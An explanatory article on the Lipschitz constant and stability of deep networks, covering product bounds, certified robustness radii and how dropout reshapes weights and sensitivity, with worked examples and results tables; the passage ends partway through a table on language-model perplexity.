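# How dropout, batch normalisation and skip connections affect the Lipschitz constant and stability of deep networks

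## What does it mean for a deep network to be stable, and how is that measured?

A deep neural network is a function computed in many successive steps, called layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers introduced dropout, batch normalisation and skip connections between 2012 and 2015 to make deep networks easier to train, or more accurate on data outside the training set. Nearly every large network now uses skip connections and some form of normalisation.

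People often also credit dropout, batch normalisation and skip connections with keeping a network's weights small, or with making its output less sensitive to small changes in the input. They usually call all of this "stability", but a network can have some of these properties without the others.

### Disturbing the input, disturbing the weights

A deep network can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as an image, and θ is the set of all its weights. Either x or θ can change.

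A network in use is stable if, with its weights fixed, a small change in the input x barely changes the output. Ordinary image classifiers are unstable in this sense. An attacker can usually find an adversarial example, an input slightly altered to make the network err, and the alteration is often too small for a person to notice.

The second kind of stability concerns changes in the weights θ while the input x stays fixed. Each training step changes θ, and if a small change moves the outputs a lot, the steps have to be tiny or training diverges. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) describes how small changes to the weights "amplify as the network becomes deeper".

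A network can be insensitive to its input but sensitive to its weights, or the reverse, even with only two weights and no non-linearity. Let f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, with w₁ = w₂ = 0.1 and x = 1000, so that the output is 10. Raising x by 1 changes the output by 0.01, while raising w₁ by only 0.01 changes it by 1. With w₁ = w₂ = 10 and x = 0.01, the output changes 100 times as fast as the input but only a tenth as fast as w₁. So when a component lets engineers train with larger steps, that is evidence of stability to changes in the weights, but it doesn't show how the trained network will respond to a doctored image.

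### The Lipschitz constant

The standard measure for both kinds of stability is the Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define it as the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. A network with L = 10 can turn an input change of length 0.1 into an output change of length 1 at most. Unless something else is stated, "Lipschitz constant" will mean this quantity, with respect to the input and in the Euclidean norm.

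The Lipschitz constant of a matrix W is its operator norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. This equals the largest singular value of W, which for a diagonal matrix is the largest entry in absolute value. A network has a Jacobian at each input x, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, which describes how the output responds to very small changes near x. The network's Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm over all inputs. A network that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and keeps the rest, has kinks where the derivative may not exist, but these occupy a negligible part of the input space and can be ignored.

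The global Lipschitz constant is a worst case over every possible input, including inputs unlike any the network would receive in practice. A local Lipschitz constant restricts x and y to a region, typically a small neighbourhood of one input. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, show that the local constant is also the largest Jacobian norm within the region, with a suitable generalised Jacobian at the kinks. A function can have a finite local constant but no finite global one. For example, the slope of x² grows without limit, so it has no finite global constant, but on the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 2. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, also have finite local constants but no finite global one.

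The parameter Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change per unit change in the weights, with the input held fixed. For a network of two or more layers it has no finite global value, because the layers' weights multiply one another, so researchers evaluate it around the weights that training visits. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) showed that the input constant during training is at most its starting value plus a term proportional to the parameter constant times the total distance the weights have travelled. This bound still allows large increases. In their network with one hidden layer of 256 units, sensitivity to the input, measured on the training data, grew 63-fold between initialisation and the end of training.

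### What the three components compute

During training, dropout randomly switches off hidden units. For each training example, every hidden unit stays active with keep probability p and otherwise outputs zero. At inference, when the trained network is in use, all units are active, and the network multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by p so that the next layer receives about the same total input as in training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) used p = 0.5, which halved the weights. The aim was to reduce overfitting. A large network trained on few examples develops units that help only in combination with particular other units, and these combinations fail on new data. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors on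 10,000 test images. Dropout combined with a cap on the length of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network. In training mode it takes one channel x, computes the mean μ and variance σ² of that channel over the current batch of examples, and outputs

y = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

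where γ (gamma, the scale parameter) and β are learned numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In inference mode the formula is the same, but fixed, stored estimates of the mean and variance take the place of the batch's own. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to stop the distribution of each layer's inputs from shifting whenever the layers before it changed. They reported that a strong image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. The two modes matter for sensitivity. In training mode the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch, so the network is not strictly a function of one input. In inference mode each channel just undergoes a fixed multiplication and a shift, and one can fold the multiplier into the neighbouring weights. The weights that result, after this folding and after dropout's factor p, are the effective weights: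 the ones the network in fact applies when it is in use.

A skip connection carries a block's input x around a short stack of ordinary layers, called the residual branch F, and adds it to their output, so the block computes x + F(x). *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) popularised the design as a remedy for the degradation problem, in which adding layers to a plain network beyond a certain depth makes even its training error worse. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, pushing F to zero is easier than training a stack of non-linear layers to copy the input.

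Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, batch normalisation to speed up training, and skip connections to make very deep networks easier to train. None of them was designed to limit how much the output changes when the input changes, so any such limit would be a side effect.

### The product bound, and how loose it can be

Lipschitz constants of functions applied one after the other multiply, or more exactly, the constant of the chain is at most the product of the links' constants. ReLU has constant 1. So for a plain ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K,

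L ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_K‖.

This product bound takes seconds to compute and extends to most standard layers. A batch normalisation layer in inference mode contributes its own factor, and a residual block contributes at most one plus the constant of its branch. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does, which engineers can ensure by, for instance, holding every factor at 1 or below. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of the field, corrects a few constants for non-linear functions that earlier papers had set too high. The constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, where the literature often gives 1 for both.

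The product bound can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose a network has two layers with weights W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2) and a ReLU between them. Each matrix has operator norm 2, so the product bound is 4. For an input (x₁, x₂), the first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, the ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, and the second layer halves the first entry and doubles the second. The output is (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)), which is the ReLU of the input, so the true constant is 1.

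If W₂ is diag(2, 0.5) instead, the matrices have the same entries and norms as before, and the product bound is again 4. But now both layers stretch the same direction, the first output is 4·max(0, x₁), and the true constant is 4. The two networks have weights of the same size, but their sensitivity differs by a factor of four because it depends on whether the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

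Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much the misalignment between layers loosens the product bound. The bound is exact only if each activation maps the most-stretched output direction of one layer onto the most-stretched input direction of the next. If the directions are random, the layers are wide, and each matrix has one dominant direction, each ReLU layer lowers the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the bound. For a five-layer network, which has four ReLU layers, that is a factor of π⁴, or about 97. Real weight matrices do not fully satisfy these assumptions, so this is a best case for how much the bound can be tightened. Scaman and Virmaux also built a tighter upper bound, SeqLip, which accounts for the misalignment between neighbouring layers. They tested both bounds on small networks with 20 units per layer and only two inputs, where a fine grid search over the input plane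 comes close to the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search (close to the truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The true constant less than triples between four and ten layers, while the product bound grows almost 600-fold. On AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with eight layers of weights, the product bound was 3.62 × 10⁷ and SeqLip was about 5.45 × 10⁶. Scaman and Virmaux thought the product bound was probably well above the true value, but could not say by how much.

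Small weights give a small product bound, which guarantees a small Lipschitz constant if the product is small enough. But reducing the weights does not always reduce the constant. Jordan and Dimakis trained one small architecture on synthetic data under several regimes and computed the local constant exactly each time. A penalty on large weights, the textbook way to keep them small, left the network with a higher constant than no penalty did. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds, lowered the constant most. These results come from one toy setting, so they provide a counterexample but do not establish a general law.

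### From a constant to a guarantee

An upper bound on L makes it possible to prove that no small perturbation can change a classifier's answer. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the usual argument.

A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the highest. Let M be the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the best of the others, and let someone add a perturbation of length r to the input. The vector of scores then moves by at most L·r. To overturn the answer, the correct score has to fall by some amount a and a rival's has to rise by some amount b, with a + b at least M. These are two coordinates of the same movement, so a² + b² ≤ L²r². Under that constraint the sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, and then it is √2·L·r. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·r, and the answer cannot change as long as

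r < M/(√2·L).

With M = 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2/14.14, or about 0.14. No perturbation shorter than that can change the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and whose predicted class provably stays the same under any perturbation up to a stated size.

The formula also shows why a Lipschitz constant alone is a poor measure of robustness. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes both L and M ten times as large, so the classifier's answers and the radius stay the same. Comparing two networks by their Lipschitz constants is only fair if their margins are comparable too.

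The proof also works with any upper bound in place of L, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Their computed bound was up to about 40 times the largest slope they could find by searching. Because a search can underestimate the true constant, the figure of 40 may overstate how loose the bound was. Two further gaps, between the global and the local constant and between the local constant and the smallest perturbation that an attack found, were factors of 1.13 and 1.82. Together, the three factors explain why the median certified radius was 0.012 when the median attack needed a perturbation of 0.97. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the loose bound rather than from using a Lipschitz constant. A bound 40 times too large would cut the radius in the worked example from 0.14 to about 0.0035.

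### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. For a given input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its input along unchanged) or off (it outputs zero), and while this on/off pattern stays the same, the whole network acts as a single matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm among the matrices for patterns that some input can produce. A network with 60 hidden units has up to 2⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁸.

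Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with two layers, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Their proof starts from a known hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube. They choose the weights of a two-layer network so that each on-off pattern represents a point in the cube, and the squared operator norm for that pattern equals the value of the quadratic at that point. Finding the network's Lipschitz constant therefore solves the original problem.

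Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard, at least in theory. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of logic puzzles (the exponential time hypothesis), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. They proved this for two other measures of vector length, the sum of absolute entries and the largest absolute entry. This is a worst-case result, and the constant may be easier to approximate for actual networks.

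The local Lipschitz constant of a very small network can be computed exactly. Jordan and Dimakis turned the search over activation patterns into a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial solvers exist, and solved it for networks with 60 or 70 hidden units in about a minute on average. They used the exact values to check methods that need less computation. On a network that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, the largest gradient at randomly chosen test points was 42% below the exact constant, while the product bound was 213% above it. On synthetic data, the errors were 33% below and 997% above. The comparison put the product bound at a disadvantage, because it is computed in the Euclidean norm and they had to convert it.

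Several methods give tighter bounds than the product bound without computing the exact constant. LipSDP, the best known, uses the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, and solves one large optimisation problem to find the smallest bound that follows from it. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its bounds are often tight, but the problem grows with depth and takes a lot of time and memory for deep networks. Newer methods such as ECLipsE approximate LipSDP with much less computation and give nearly as tight bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts the approach to local constants by working out, layer by layer, which values the signals can take when the input stays near a given point, and narrowing the range of possible slopes accordingly.

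### Bracketing the constant from both sides

For large networks, the practical approach is to bound the true Lipschitz constant from above and below. The product bound is the upper bound. The Jacobian lower bound is the largest operator norm of the Jacobian at any point in a chosen data set. The true constant is the supremum of this norm over all inputs, so it is at least as large as the maximum over a sample. Khromov and Singh applied this approach systematically.

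Their simplest case is a toy classifier with two inputs, for which they could also estimate the true Lipschitz constant. They drew 45 points from three overlapping clusters and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all 45 correctly. The Jacobian lower bound was 135.8 and the product upper bound was 389.1. They then evaluated the Jacobian at a million points spread over the square from which the data came. The largest norm was 144.2, and a search over a square twice as wide gave the same number. The lower bound was 6% below this value, and the upper bound was 2.7 times as large. The lower bound was close because, as a plot of the function shows, the function is steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points always lie close to a boundary.

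For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier with skip connections, trained on the million or so photographs in ImageNet, the two bounds are about 40 orders of magnitude apart, which is too far to be useful. Even before training, the product bound is around 10²⁷. Computing the lower bound over all of ImageNet for one snapshot of the network takes nearly as much work as training it from scratch, because each photograph has a Jacobian of 1,000 by 150,528 entries. The reported lower bound therefore uses 200,000 images.

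To see how much a subset of images underestimates the largest Jacobian norm, they computed the Jacobian at every training image for the smaller ResNet18. Random subsets of 50,000 images gave a largest norm of about 220 on average, and subsets of 400,000 gave 262. The shortfalls they report imply a maximum of about 279 on the full set. The lower bound keeps rising slowly as more images are added. They also looked for larger norms between the data points by averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest norms, and the norms rose by less than a factor of two. On six small networks for CIFAR-10, another image data set, moving the inputs to adversarially chosen positions nearby changed the bound by 6% or less, sometimes downwards.

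Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound tracks what they call the effective constant, the largest slope on and around realistic data, much more faithfully than the product bound does. The evidence for this is good, but the evidence that the lower bound tracks the true constant over all inputs is weaker. In the few small cases where the true constant is known, sampling at data points underestimates it by 5% to about 40%. The ten-layer network in the table above has one of the larger gaps, with 10.0 from data points and 17.1 from the grid search. No one has a comparable check for a network the size of ResNet50, which could have a steep region far from any photograph.

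A small product bound can prove, through the margin certificate, that a network is insensitive, but a large one is compatible with almost any true Lipschitz constant. A Jacobian lower bound can prove that a network is sensitive at a particular input, but a small lower bound doesn't certify that the network is insensitive, because an attacker can choose inputs outside the data set.

The two bounds can also behave differently in the same network. Late in ResNet50's training, the product bound grew roughly as the seventh power of the number of passes through the data, while the lower bound grew roughly as the square root. In another experiment, Khromov and Singh penalised the lower bound during training. The error on new data fell, but the product bound hardly changed.

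This makes it hard to determine whether dropout, batch normalisation or a skip connection lowers a network's Lipschitz constant. Proving it for a given pair of networks would require the upper bound of the network with the component to be below the lower bound of the one without it. That is impossible with the product bound when the gap is 40 orders of magnitude, so nearly all the evidence on large networks compares a single bound, or the success rate of a single attack, with and without the component.

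## Does dropout shrink a network's weights?

Dropout can shrink a network's weights by changing which weights training arrives at, but this effect depends on the data and can be close to zero in a wide layer. The original method also multiplies the weights by the keep probability p after training, which halves them at the usual p = 0.5. This factor is only a scaling convention.

### The factor p

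*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes two forms of the method. In the classical form, a hidden unit with activation h and outgoing weight w sends the next unit w·h or 0 during training, and p·w·h at inference, where p is the probability of keeping the unit.

The modern form, which most current software uses, divides the activations of the kept units by p during training and leaves the weights unchanged at inference. If its stored weight is v, the next unit receives v·h/p or 0 in training and v·h at inference. When v = p·w, where w is the weight stored in the classical form, the two forms deliver exactly the same signals in training and at inference, whichever units drop out. For example, with p = 0.5, the classical form might store a weight of 3 and halve it after training, while the modern form stores 1.5 throughout.

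Gradient-based training gives matching weights only if the modern form starts with weights p times as large and, for plain gradient descent, uses a learning rate p² times as large.

The useful comparison is between the effective weights of a network trained with dropout and those of the same network trained without it, because no network in use has the stored weight of 3. One of Srivastava and colleagues' variants multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p. This leaves the average signal unchanged, so the weights need no rescaling by p. On MNIST this version had a test error of 0.95%, against 1.08% for ordinary dropout, and on CIFAR-10 the two were about equal.

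The factor matters when a product bound is computed from stored weights. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that, with ReLU units, scaling the activations by p is equivalent to scaling the next weight matrix, and therefore its operator norm, by p. If a classical-form network applies dropout with p = 0.5 in front of four layers, the product bound from its stored weights is 16 times the bound from its effective weights. The rescaling preserves the mean of the next layer's input but not its variance, which causes trouble when batch normalisation follows dropout.

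### The real effect in a linear model

In linear regression, dropout's effect on the weights has an exact formula. Suppose a model predicts y_i, the target for example i, as the sum of w_j·x_ij over its features j, and training applies dropout to the features in the modern form. Feature j then contributes w_j·x_ij/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. On average it contributes w_j·x_ij, the same as without dropout. The variance of its contribution is

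w_j²·x_ij²·(1 − p)/p.

The features drop out independently, so their variances add up. The expected squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Summed over all examples, dropout training therefore minimises

Σ_i (y_i − Σ_j w_j·x_ij)² + ((1 − p)/p)·Σ_j E_j·w_j²,

where E_j = Σ_i x_ij² is the energy of feature j. The first term is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty on squared weights, like weight decay, except that each weight's penalty is proportional to the energy of its feature.

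Suppose p = 0.5, so that (1 − p)/p = 1, and a single feature with energy 1 has a true weight of 2. Dropout then minimises (2 − w)² + w², which gives w = 1. In this case dropout does shrink the weight, to half its value without dropout.

If the data contain two identical copies of the feature, the objective becomes (2 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂². The minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 2/3, so the combined weight is 4/3. With k copies, each has weight 2/(k + 1).

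| Copies of the feature | Weight on each | Combined weight (2 without dropout) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

Redundancy weakens the shrinkage because dropping one of many copies changes the prediction less. With ten copies the combined weight falls by only 9%, although the classical form still halves every stored weight at the end. Dropout also favours splitting the weight evenly among the copies. Without it, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, so weights of 2 and 0 are as good as 1 and 1.

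The energy term makes dropout very different from weight decay when features have different scales. Suppose the single feature's values shrink by a factor of 100, so that its true weight is 200. Its energy falls by a factor of 10,000, but the best weight under dropout is 100, still half the true weight. Ordinary weight decay of the same strength gives a weight of about 0.02, which almost eliminates the feature's effect on the output.

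### Classifiers and rare features

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended this analysis to a family of models that includes logistic regression, the simplest classifier. They showed that dropout adds a penalty that does not depend on the labels, and that for small amounts of noise it is approximately

½·((1 − p)/p)·Σ_i q_i(1 − q_i)·Σ_j x_ij²·w_j²,

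where q_i is the predicted probability for example i. They read this as adaptive weight decay, in which the strength of the penalty on each weight depends on the data. An example adds nothing to the penalty on w_j if feature j is absent from it, and little if the prediction is confident. At q = 0.5 the factor q(1 − q) is 0.25, while at q = 0.99 it is about 0.01. A rare feature can therefore carry a large weight cheaply, as long as the model is confident whenever the feature appears.

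Wager and colleagues simulated this case with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples where some useful feature was active, logistic regression was right 73% of the time with dropout and 66% with weight decay. Dropout did better because it let some weights stay large.

In a classifier, dropout may not limit the weights at all. Take one feature that always equals 1, a label that is always positive, and p = 0.5. Under dropout the model sees an input of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected loss is

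½·ln 2 + ½·ln(1 + e^(−2w)).

The first term is constant and the second keeps falling as w grows, so no finite weight is best. This is also true without dropout, but any amount of weight decay would make the best weight finite.

### Deep ReLU networks

Dropout resembles weight decay even less in networks with hidden layers. Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, analysed ReLU networks with squared error and dropout on both the inputs and the hidden units. They define the dropout penalty as the average error over all patterns of dropped units (the dropout criterion) minus the full network's error on the data (the risk).

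Rescaling the input features provably has no effect on how well the networks that minimise the dropout criterion fit the data. If one feature's values shrink by a factor of 100, multiplying its first-layer weights by 100 restores the same output under every pattern of dropped units. A feature with small values can therefore have large weights without raising the dropout criterion. This makes the network less stable, since a change of fixed size in that feature now moves the output 100 times as far. In a small experiment with input scales from 0.5 to 1.5, the training error barely depended on the scale with dropout, but did depend on it with weight decay.

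Moving scale between layers doesn't change the dropout penalty either. If one layer's weights grow by a factor of 1,000 and the next layer's shrink by the same factor, the network computes the same function, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. (Any biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, must be rescaled to match.) The dropout criterion, the risk, the input Lipschitz constant and the product bound also stay the same, so the rescaling doesn't make the network less stable to changes in its input. But individual weights can become arbitrarily large, and the network's sensitivity to changes in its weights can be very different. Weight decay rules out such lopsided networks because it penalises every squared weight.

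The dropout penalty can even be negative. Helmbold and Long's example has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with every weight equal to 1 and no biases. The input is (1, −1) and the label is 8. Without dropout, both hidden units compute 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0 and the risk is 8² = 64. With p = 0.5, there are 16 equally likely patterns of kept and dropped units, and dropout doubles every kept value. The hidden units receive a positive signal only if the first input is kept and the second is dropped, so the output is 0 in all other cases.

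| Pattern | Probability | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input kept, second dropped, both hidden units kept | 1/16 | 8 | 0 |
| First input kept, second dropped, one hidden unit kept | 2/16 | 4 | 16 |
| All other patterns | 13/16 | 0 | 64 |

The criterion is (0 + 2·16 + 13·64)/16 = 54, so the penalty is 54 − 64 = −10. Dropout training favours these weights because the noise raises the average output from 0 to 1, closer to the label of 8. With the same weights and input but a label of y, the penalty is 6 − 2y, which is +6 when y = 0. In Wager and colleagues' models, the penalty never depends on the label and is never negative.

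The same network also shows that more dropout need not mean a larger penalty. For a general keep probability, the penalty with label 8 works out as

2(1 − p²)/p² − 32(1 − p).

The penalty is 0 at p = 1, falls to its minimum of −10 at p = 0.5, and then rises steeply to about 22 at p = 0.2. If all weights, inputs and biases are positive, every ReLU stays on, the network behaves like a linear one, and the penalty cannot be negative.

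The penalty can also grow exponentially with depth. A network with two inputs, two units in each hidden layer, and every weight and input equal to 1 has an output of 2^d, where d is the number of layers of weights. If the label equals this output, the risk is zero, but at p = 0.5 Helmbold and Long's calculation gives a dropout penalty of 4^d·(1.5^d − 1). As d increases from 2 to 10, the penalty rises from 20 to about 59 million, while the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, rises from 6 to 38.

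Much of that growth comes from the growing output, and the rest depends on the layers being narrow. With ten layers of two units each, the penalty is about 57 times the squared output. With 1,000 units per layer, it is about 0.01 times the squared output, because the units in a wide layer with equal weights are redundant copies of one another.

Helmbold and Long (2016) write in *Dropout Versus Weight Decay for Deep Networks* that dropout "allows large weights, but discourages the computation of large values". To illustrate this, they built an extreme case, a network of 20 layers with two units each and a single training example whose label is about 2 × 10²⁶. Weights of 20 are enough to produce that output, and with mild weight decay the best network has a squared error below 1. With dropout at p = 2/3, the best network has a squared error above 10⁵¹. In the reverse case, where the inputs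 are tiny and the network needs large weights, the squared error is below 1/8 with dropout, compared with 1 with weight decay.

Dropout can also produce negative weights that the task doesn't need. If the label is 1 when all inputs are 1 and 0 when all are 0, a network can predict it by adding up the inputs with positive weights. But Helmbold and Long proved that with more than 18 inputs and wide enough hidden layers, every network that minimises the dropout criterion uses negative weights. These let the network cancel some of the noise from dropout. For instance, if each unit in a group fires only when its own input is on and all earlier inputs are off, then when the inputs are all 1, exactly one unit fires unless every input is dropped. When they trained 1,000 pairs of networks on such data, the network with dropout ended up with more negative weights in 584 pairs and fewer in 338.

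### Equalised units and path regularisation

Linear networks with one hidden layer are simple enough for a complete answer. They compute U·Vᵀ·x, where V holds the weights into the hidden units and U the weights out of them. Each hidden unit i has an incoming weight vector v_i and an outgoing one u_i. For squared error and uncorrelated inputs of unit energy, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, showed that dropout on the hidden units adds the penalty

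((1 − p)/p)·Σ_i ‖u_i‖²·‖v_i‖².

This follows from the linear regression formula with hidden units in place of features, since unit i has average energy ‖v_i‖² and outgoing weights u_i.

For a fixed sum of the products ‖u_i‖·‖v_i‖, the penalty is lowest when the products are equal, because that minimises the sum of their squares. Mianjy and colleagues proved that every linear network of this kind can be rewritten, without changing the function it computes, so that the products are equal and their sum is as small as possible. Every network that minimises the dropout objective is therefore equalised, with the same product for every hidden unit. When they trained linear networks with 20 and 80 hidden units, the variance of the products fell steadily to zero, and it fell faster with more dropout.

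The penalty is also a known quantity, the square of the path regulariser. The path regulariser is computed by multiplying the squared weights along each route from an input through a hidden unit to an output, adding up these products and taking the square root. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves every product unchanged, which is the invariance Helmbold and Long found. In *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, Mianjy and Arora found that the dropout penalty in deep linear networks consists of a path regulariser plus other terms that this rescaling also leaves unchanged.

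Equalised units need not be small, but in this linear setting dropout shrinks the function as a whole. It lowers every singular value of the matrix U·Vᵀ by the same amount, and any that would become negative are set to zero. Suppose the true matrix has singular values 2 and 1, and p = 0.5. With two hidden units, dropout lowers them to 1.25 and 0.25. The largest singular value is the Lipschitz constant, so it falls by more than a third. With 100 hidden units the values are about 1.97 and 0.97, so extra width removes most of the effect, as it did with the copied feature.

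These theorems cover linear networks with squared error and do not extend to ReLU classifiers trained on images, so experiments are needed to determine whether dropout lowers the Lipschitz constant of those classifiers.

### The max-norm constraint

Srivastava and colleagues used a separate rule, the max-norm constraint, to keep the weights small rather than relying on dropout. They recommend training dropout networks with 10 to 100 times the usual learning rate and with high momentum (a running average of past steps), partly because the noise from dropout makes many of the gradients cancel out. They note that these settings sometimes make the weights grow very large, which the max-norm constraint prevents. Whenever the vector of weights coming into a hidden unit becomes longer than a fixed constant c, training scales it back to length c. Typical values of c are 3 to 4, and they used 2 for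 their MNIST networks.

They compared the options on MNIST with one architecture.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.62% |
| Max-norm | 1.35% |
| Dropout and weight decay | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm | 1.05% |

Dropout and the constraint both help, and combining them works best. But on a speech recognition task, adding the constraint when fine-tuning pretrained networks gave no improvement.

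The max-norm constraint caps weights, but the effective limit depends on the form of dropout. With c = 2 and p = 0.5, the effective weight vectors can have length at most 1 in the classical form, which halves the weights after training, and at most 2 in the modern form, which does not.

Even then, the constraint limits the operator norm only weakly, because it applies to each unit separately. A layer of 1,024 units with effective weight vectors of length 1 can have an operator norm of up to √1024 = 32, which it reaches when all the units respond to the same direction in the input. The product bound for two such layers can be as high as 1,024.

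## Does dropout make a network less sensitive to its input?

Dropout alone guarantees nothing about how a trained network responds to small changes in its input. In one experiment, the Jacobian lower bound on the Lipschitz constant fell as the dropout rate increased. But in most direct tests, networks trained with dropout were about as easy to attack as networks trained without it, unless training also included adversarial examples.

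### What follows from the mask

For each training example, dropout multiplies a layer's activations by a diagonal matrix, the mask, whose entries are 0 for dropped units. In the classical form, the entries for kept units are 1, so the mask's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. In the modern form, they are 1/p, where p is the probability of keeping a unit, so the constant is at most 1/p. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) proves the modern bound in a short lemma.

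Even a mask with norm 1 can make a network more sensitive by removing a unit that cancels another. Suppose two hidden units both compute h = x for positive x, and the output is 10·h₁ − 10·h₂. The full network outputs 0 for all positive x, so its slope there is 0. If classical dropout removes the second unit, the output becomes 10x and the slope becomes 10.

Dropout's random mask is not applied at inference, so any lasting effect on sensitivity must come through the trained weights, apart from the fixed factor p that the classical form keeps. That factor can still affect a certificate. Gouk and colleagues, who cap each layer's operator norm during training, expect to need a looser cap with dropout because p already lowers the layer's constant. *LipShiFT* (2025), a vision transformer (a transformer for images) built for certified robustness, had its highest certified accuracy and its lowest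 ordinary accuracy at a dropout rate of 0.6, the highest tried. The paper attributes the high certified accuracy to dropout's rescaling, which enters its computation of the Lipschitz constant, so the result is weak evidence that dropout makes the learned function smoother.

### The penalty on sensitivity to hidden activations

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, showed approximately what dropout penalises in a deep network. For one training example, let h be the activations of one hidden layer and G(h) the loss after the later layers process h. Dropout replaces h by h + δ. In the modern form, which keeps each unit with probability p, δ_k equals −h_k when unit k drops out and h_k·(1 − p)/p when it stays, so δ_k has mean 0 and variance h_k²·(1 − p)/p.

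A second-order Taylor expansion of the loss gives

G(h + δ) ≈ G(h) + Σ_k G′_k·δ_k + ½·Σ_k Σ_l G″_kl·δ_k·δ_l,

where G′ and G″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the activations. Now average over all masks. The first-order term vanishes because each δ_k averages 0, and the terms with k ≠ l vanish because units drop out independently. The average loss under dropout is then the ordinary loss plus

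½·((1 − p)/p)·Σ_k h_k²·G″_kk.

(The paper prints the factor with the wrong sign, which would make the variance negative.)

The second derivative G″ has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the later layers, and Wei and colleagues drop it. In a ReLU network it is zero anyway, except at the kinks. The other part depends on J_ck, the derivative of the score for class c with respect to unit k. For the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class, the penalty becomes

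½·((1 − p)/p)·Σ_k h_k²·Var_c(J_ck),

where Var_c is the variance across classes, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. With dropout on several layers, the penalties add up.

Suppose there are two classes and raising unit k by 1 raises the score of one class by 4 relative to the other. The variance is 0.25·16 = 4 if the network gives each class a probability of 50%, but only 0.0099·16, or about 0.16, if it is 99% sure. Dropout therefore penalises an active unit's strong influence on the prediction when the network is uncertain, but hardly at all when it is confident. The formula extends Wager and colleagues' formula for logistic regression, with hidden activations in place of features and derivatives in place of weights.

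To test the formula, Wei and colleagues trained language models with the penalty instead of dropout. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower is better. These are the best results on held-out text for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on a corpus of 890,000 tokens.

| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 112.04 |
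| Penalty on J with all classes weighted equally | 108.76 |
| Wei and colleagues' penalty | 84.52 |
| Dropout | 73.76 |
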